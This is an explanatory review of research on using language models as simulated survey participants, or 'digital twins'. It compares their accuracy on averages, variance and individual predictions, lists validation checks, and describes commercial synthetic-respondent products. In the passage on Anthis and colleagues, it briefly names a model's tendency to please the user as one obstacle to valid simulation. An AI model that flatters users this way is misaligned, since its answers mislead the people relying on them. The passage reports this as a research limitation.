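However, the twins' inaccuracy is partly due to how hard people are to predict. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same background data and up to 650 people's answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen no answers to the new questions, ranked people as well as a statistical model trained on about 180 people's answers.

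The twins also seemed too rational and too well informed, answering factual questions almost perfectly. In a new experiment, they did not show the human tendency to stay with a default option, but they showed it strongly in a famous experiment on the same effect. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the published result. A researcher who validates agents on classic experiments may therefore be testing the model's recall of published results.

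### Could twins replace some participants?

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested whether twins could reduce the number of participants a researcher needs to recruit. They compared people with their twins in 12 two-condition experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data. The twins' effect had the same direction as the human effect in seven experiments and the opposite direction in four. In the remaining experiment, the twins showed no effect.

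Effect sizes were often wrong too. In an experiment on how people use background statistics, the effect was 0.85 standard deviations in people and 3.85 in twins. Wang and colleagues do not report whether a narrower spread or a larger raw difference made the effect larger in twins.

Even a correct average effect doesn't make twins useful substitutes. Twins can stand in for missing people only if they predict who will answer above or below the average for their condition. To measure this, Wang and colleagues subtracted each condition's average from the answers and correlated what remained. In the best case, the share of the human sample that twins could replace is

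replaceable share = correlation²

Replacing 10% of the participants therefore requires a correlation of about 0.32. The highest in the 12 experiments was 0.26, enough to replace 6.7%, and the median was 0.03. In an experiment on how wording affects choices, the twins nearly matched the human effect (0.94 against 0.76), but the correlation was 0.003. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly hid 10% of the human answers, the twins could not make up for the loss in any experiment at its actual size.

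These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, so Wang and colleagues also tested newer models on how far Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, a question where party membership should help. People overestimated it by 24 to 38 points on four measures. From GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4, the average error fell from 44.8 to 23.3 points, but the correlation with individuals rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. Qwen3.8-27B had the smallest error, 15.8 points, still about half the average human overestimate, and its correlation was slightly lower than its predecessor's.

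| Study | Averages | Distributions | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Not scored separately | Best score 40.8 out of 100 | Not tested |
| Peng and colleagues | Off by 0.35 standard deviations | Too narrow on 154 of 164 outcomes | Average correlation 0.20 |
| Wang and colleagues, 12 experiments | Right direction in 7 | Not scored separately | Median correlation 0.03 |

The individual correlations in the last two rows aren't directly comparable, because only Wang and colleagues removed the effect of the experimental condition.

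### Is the method promising?

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that five obstacles are tractable: too little diversity, bias against particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like results produced by mechanisms unlike those of people, and failure in unfamiliar settings. In their view, most studies have used only a few of the available ways to improve accuracy. They recommend giving the model richer information about each person, training it on social science data, and asking it to predict behaviour as an expert would instead of playing a persona.

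The best evidence for simulating social behaviour with language models includes a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 preregistered experiments. GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. That result is compatible with the poor scores for individuals, because it concerns averages. It may also hide inflated effects, because figures like this usually rest on a correlation, which wouldn't change if every predicted effect were twice as large.

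Later evidence partly supports Anthis and colleagues. Interviews made simulated populations more varied, and newer models have predicted some averages better, but more capable models haven't reliably restored variety. The results Anthis and colleagues highlight also come from people answering or choosing alone, not from groups whose members influence each other.

Larooij and Törnberg are more sceptical in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). Critics have long complained that agent-based models, which simulate many programmed individuals interacting, are hard to validate. As Wu and colleagues summarise the paper, language models may make validation even harder, because a reader can inspect the rules in Schelling's model but not the process by which a language model chooses its words. This makes it hard to tell a real social mechanism from a by-product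 of the training data.

Better accuracy would not fully answer this objection, because a simulation can give the right result for the wrong reason. Anthis and colleagues accept that risk and hope that research into the inner workings of models will reduce it. The reason may not matter much when forecasting an average, but it matters a great deal when explaining why a group polarised.

Wu and colleagues take a position between these two. They want researchers to match the amount of validation to the question, report variance as well as averages, and claim only general patterns in group behaviour where variance is too low. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, 18 already limited their claims to such patterns. But nine of the 21 asked questions that depend heavily on variety, and only four of those checked both the average and the variance.

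Limiting claims to general patterns isn't always enough. Whether a riot happens is a general pattern, but in Granovetter's crowd it depends on the spread of thresholds. Researchers therefore first have to answer Wu and colleagues' question about replacing every agent with the average.

### Checks and what they catch

Some checks on simulated opinions need few or no human participants. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had models rate, on a six-point scale, how harmful false or disputed claims might be to specific groups. The models answered as men, as women and as an average person. If the simulated men average 2 and the simulated women average 4, the simulated average person should score between 2 and 4.

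A combination of model, topic and prompt wording passed if the average person's rating fell between the ratings for men and women on at least 80% of claims. Only 12 of the 96 combinations passed. Models that give men and women nearly the same rating are more likely to fail, since a little noise can push the average person's rating outside the narrow gap.

A second test compared the gap between simulated men's and women's answers with what experts would expect. There should be almost no gap on an obvious claim such as "A circle is round", but a clear one on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. Three versions of GPT-3.5 produced large gaps on abortion but also produced gaps on the obvious claims. GPT-4 had no gap on the obvious claims and almost none on abortion. A model could pass both tests and still be wrong about what people think, so the tests are better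 at ruling out a simulation than at approving one.

The table lists these and other checks.

| Check | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| Compare variance as well as averages with human data | Agents that are too alike |
| Run the same agents alone | Opinion change that conversation didn't cause |
| Paraphrase personas and prompts | Results that depend on wording |
| Compare self-reports with later behaviour, as in the six coherence tests | Traits that don't predict conduct |
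| Compare the simulated average with the simulated groups | Answers that contradict each other |
| Use a new experiment instead of a famous one | Results the model remembers |
| Match agents with a small sample of real people | Correct averages that hide poor individual predictions |

Wu and colleagues add that researchers should look for published simulations that contradict their own. One study of repeated games, in which players can cooperate or betray each other, found that models such as Llama 2 were more forgiving than people. Another found that models could refuse to cooperate ever again after a betrayal. Anyone who knew only one of these studies could draw the wrong general conclusion about how agents cooperate.

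### Four uses with different requirements

**Pilot testing** is the least demanding use of simulations. A researcher looking for ideas, objections or alternative wordings can discard bad suggestions before involving participants, and Anthis and colleagues consider simulations ready for this use. But digital twins that know nearly all the answers may not reveal that a question confuses people. A pilot with agents is also a poor basis for choosing a sample size, because their answers vary less than people's, which makes effects look larger.

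A model can predict average answers without simulating realistic individuals. Asking it directly often works as well as using a population of personas, and costs less. Researchers can then use human answers to correct the model's error. In Wang and colleagues' study of partisans, a correction based on 25 people reduced GPT-5.4's average error from 26.5 to 14.5 points, and one based on 500 people reduced it to 3.7. Most of that improvement came from the human answers. Even under favourable assumptions, adding model predictions to them helped only as much as recruiting at most about 7% more participants.

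**Explaining group dynamics** requires much more, because the agents must start with realistic differences, respond to arguments about as much as people do, and act in line with the traits that the explanation mentions. The evidence on conversations gives little reason to assume that they do. Where variety doesn't matter, as in Schelling's model, simple rules may explain the outcome more clearly than a language model could. Language models are most attractive where the content of messages and the differences between people matter, but the two failures also do the most damage there. Such simulations can still suggest explanations for researchers to test on people.

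Replacing participants with simulated people has the weakest support. Studies of how individuals or small groups differ need the information that the twins lacked, and the twins in Wang and colleagues' 12 experiments couldn't replace even a tenth of a sample.

### The commercial market

Companies already sell synthetic respondents. Peng and colleagues mention Simile, which is based on the interview study led by Joon Sung Park and raised $100 million, and Aaru, which raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion. These sums show that investors expect demand, but not how accurate the products are or how customers use them. Social scientists had been slower to adopt the method, and Anthis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that few had done so.

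Customers may struggle to judge such products by intuition. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for both people and twins. The experts' range of uncertainty included the real effect in all five experiments with people but only two of the five with twins.
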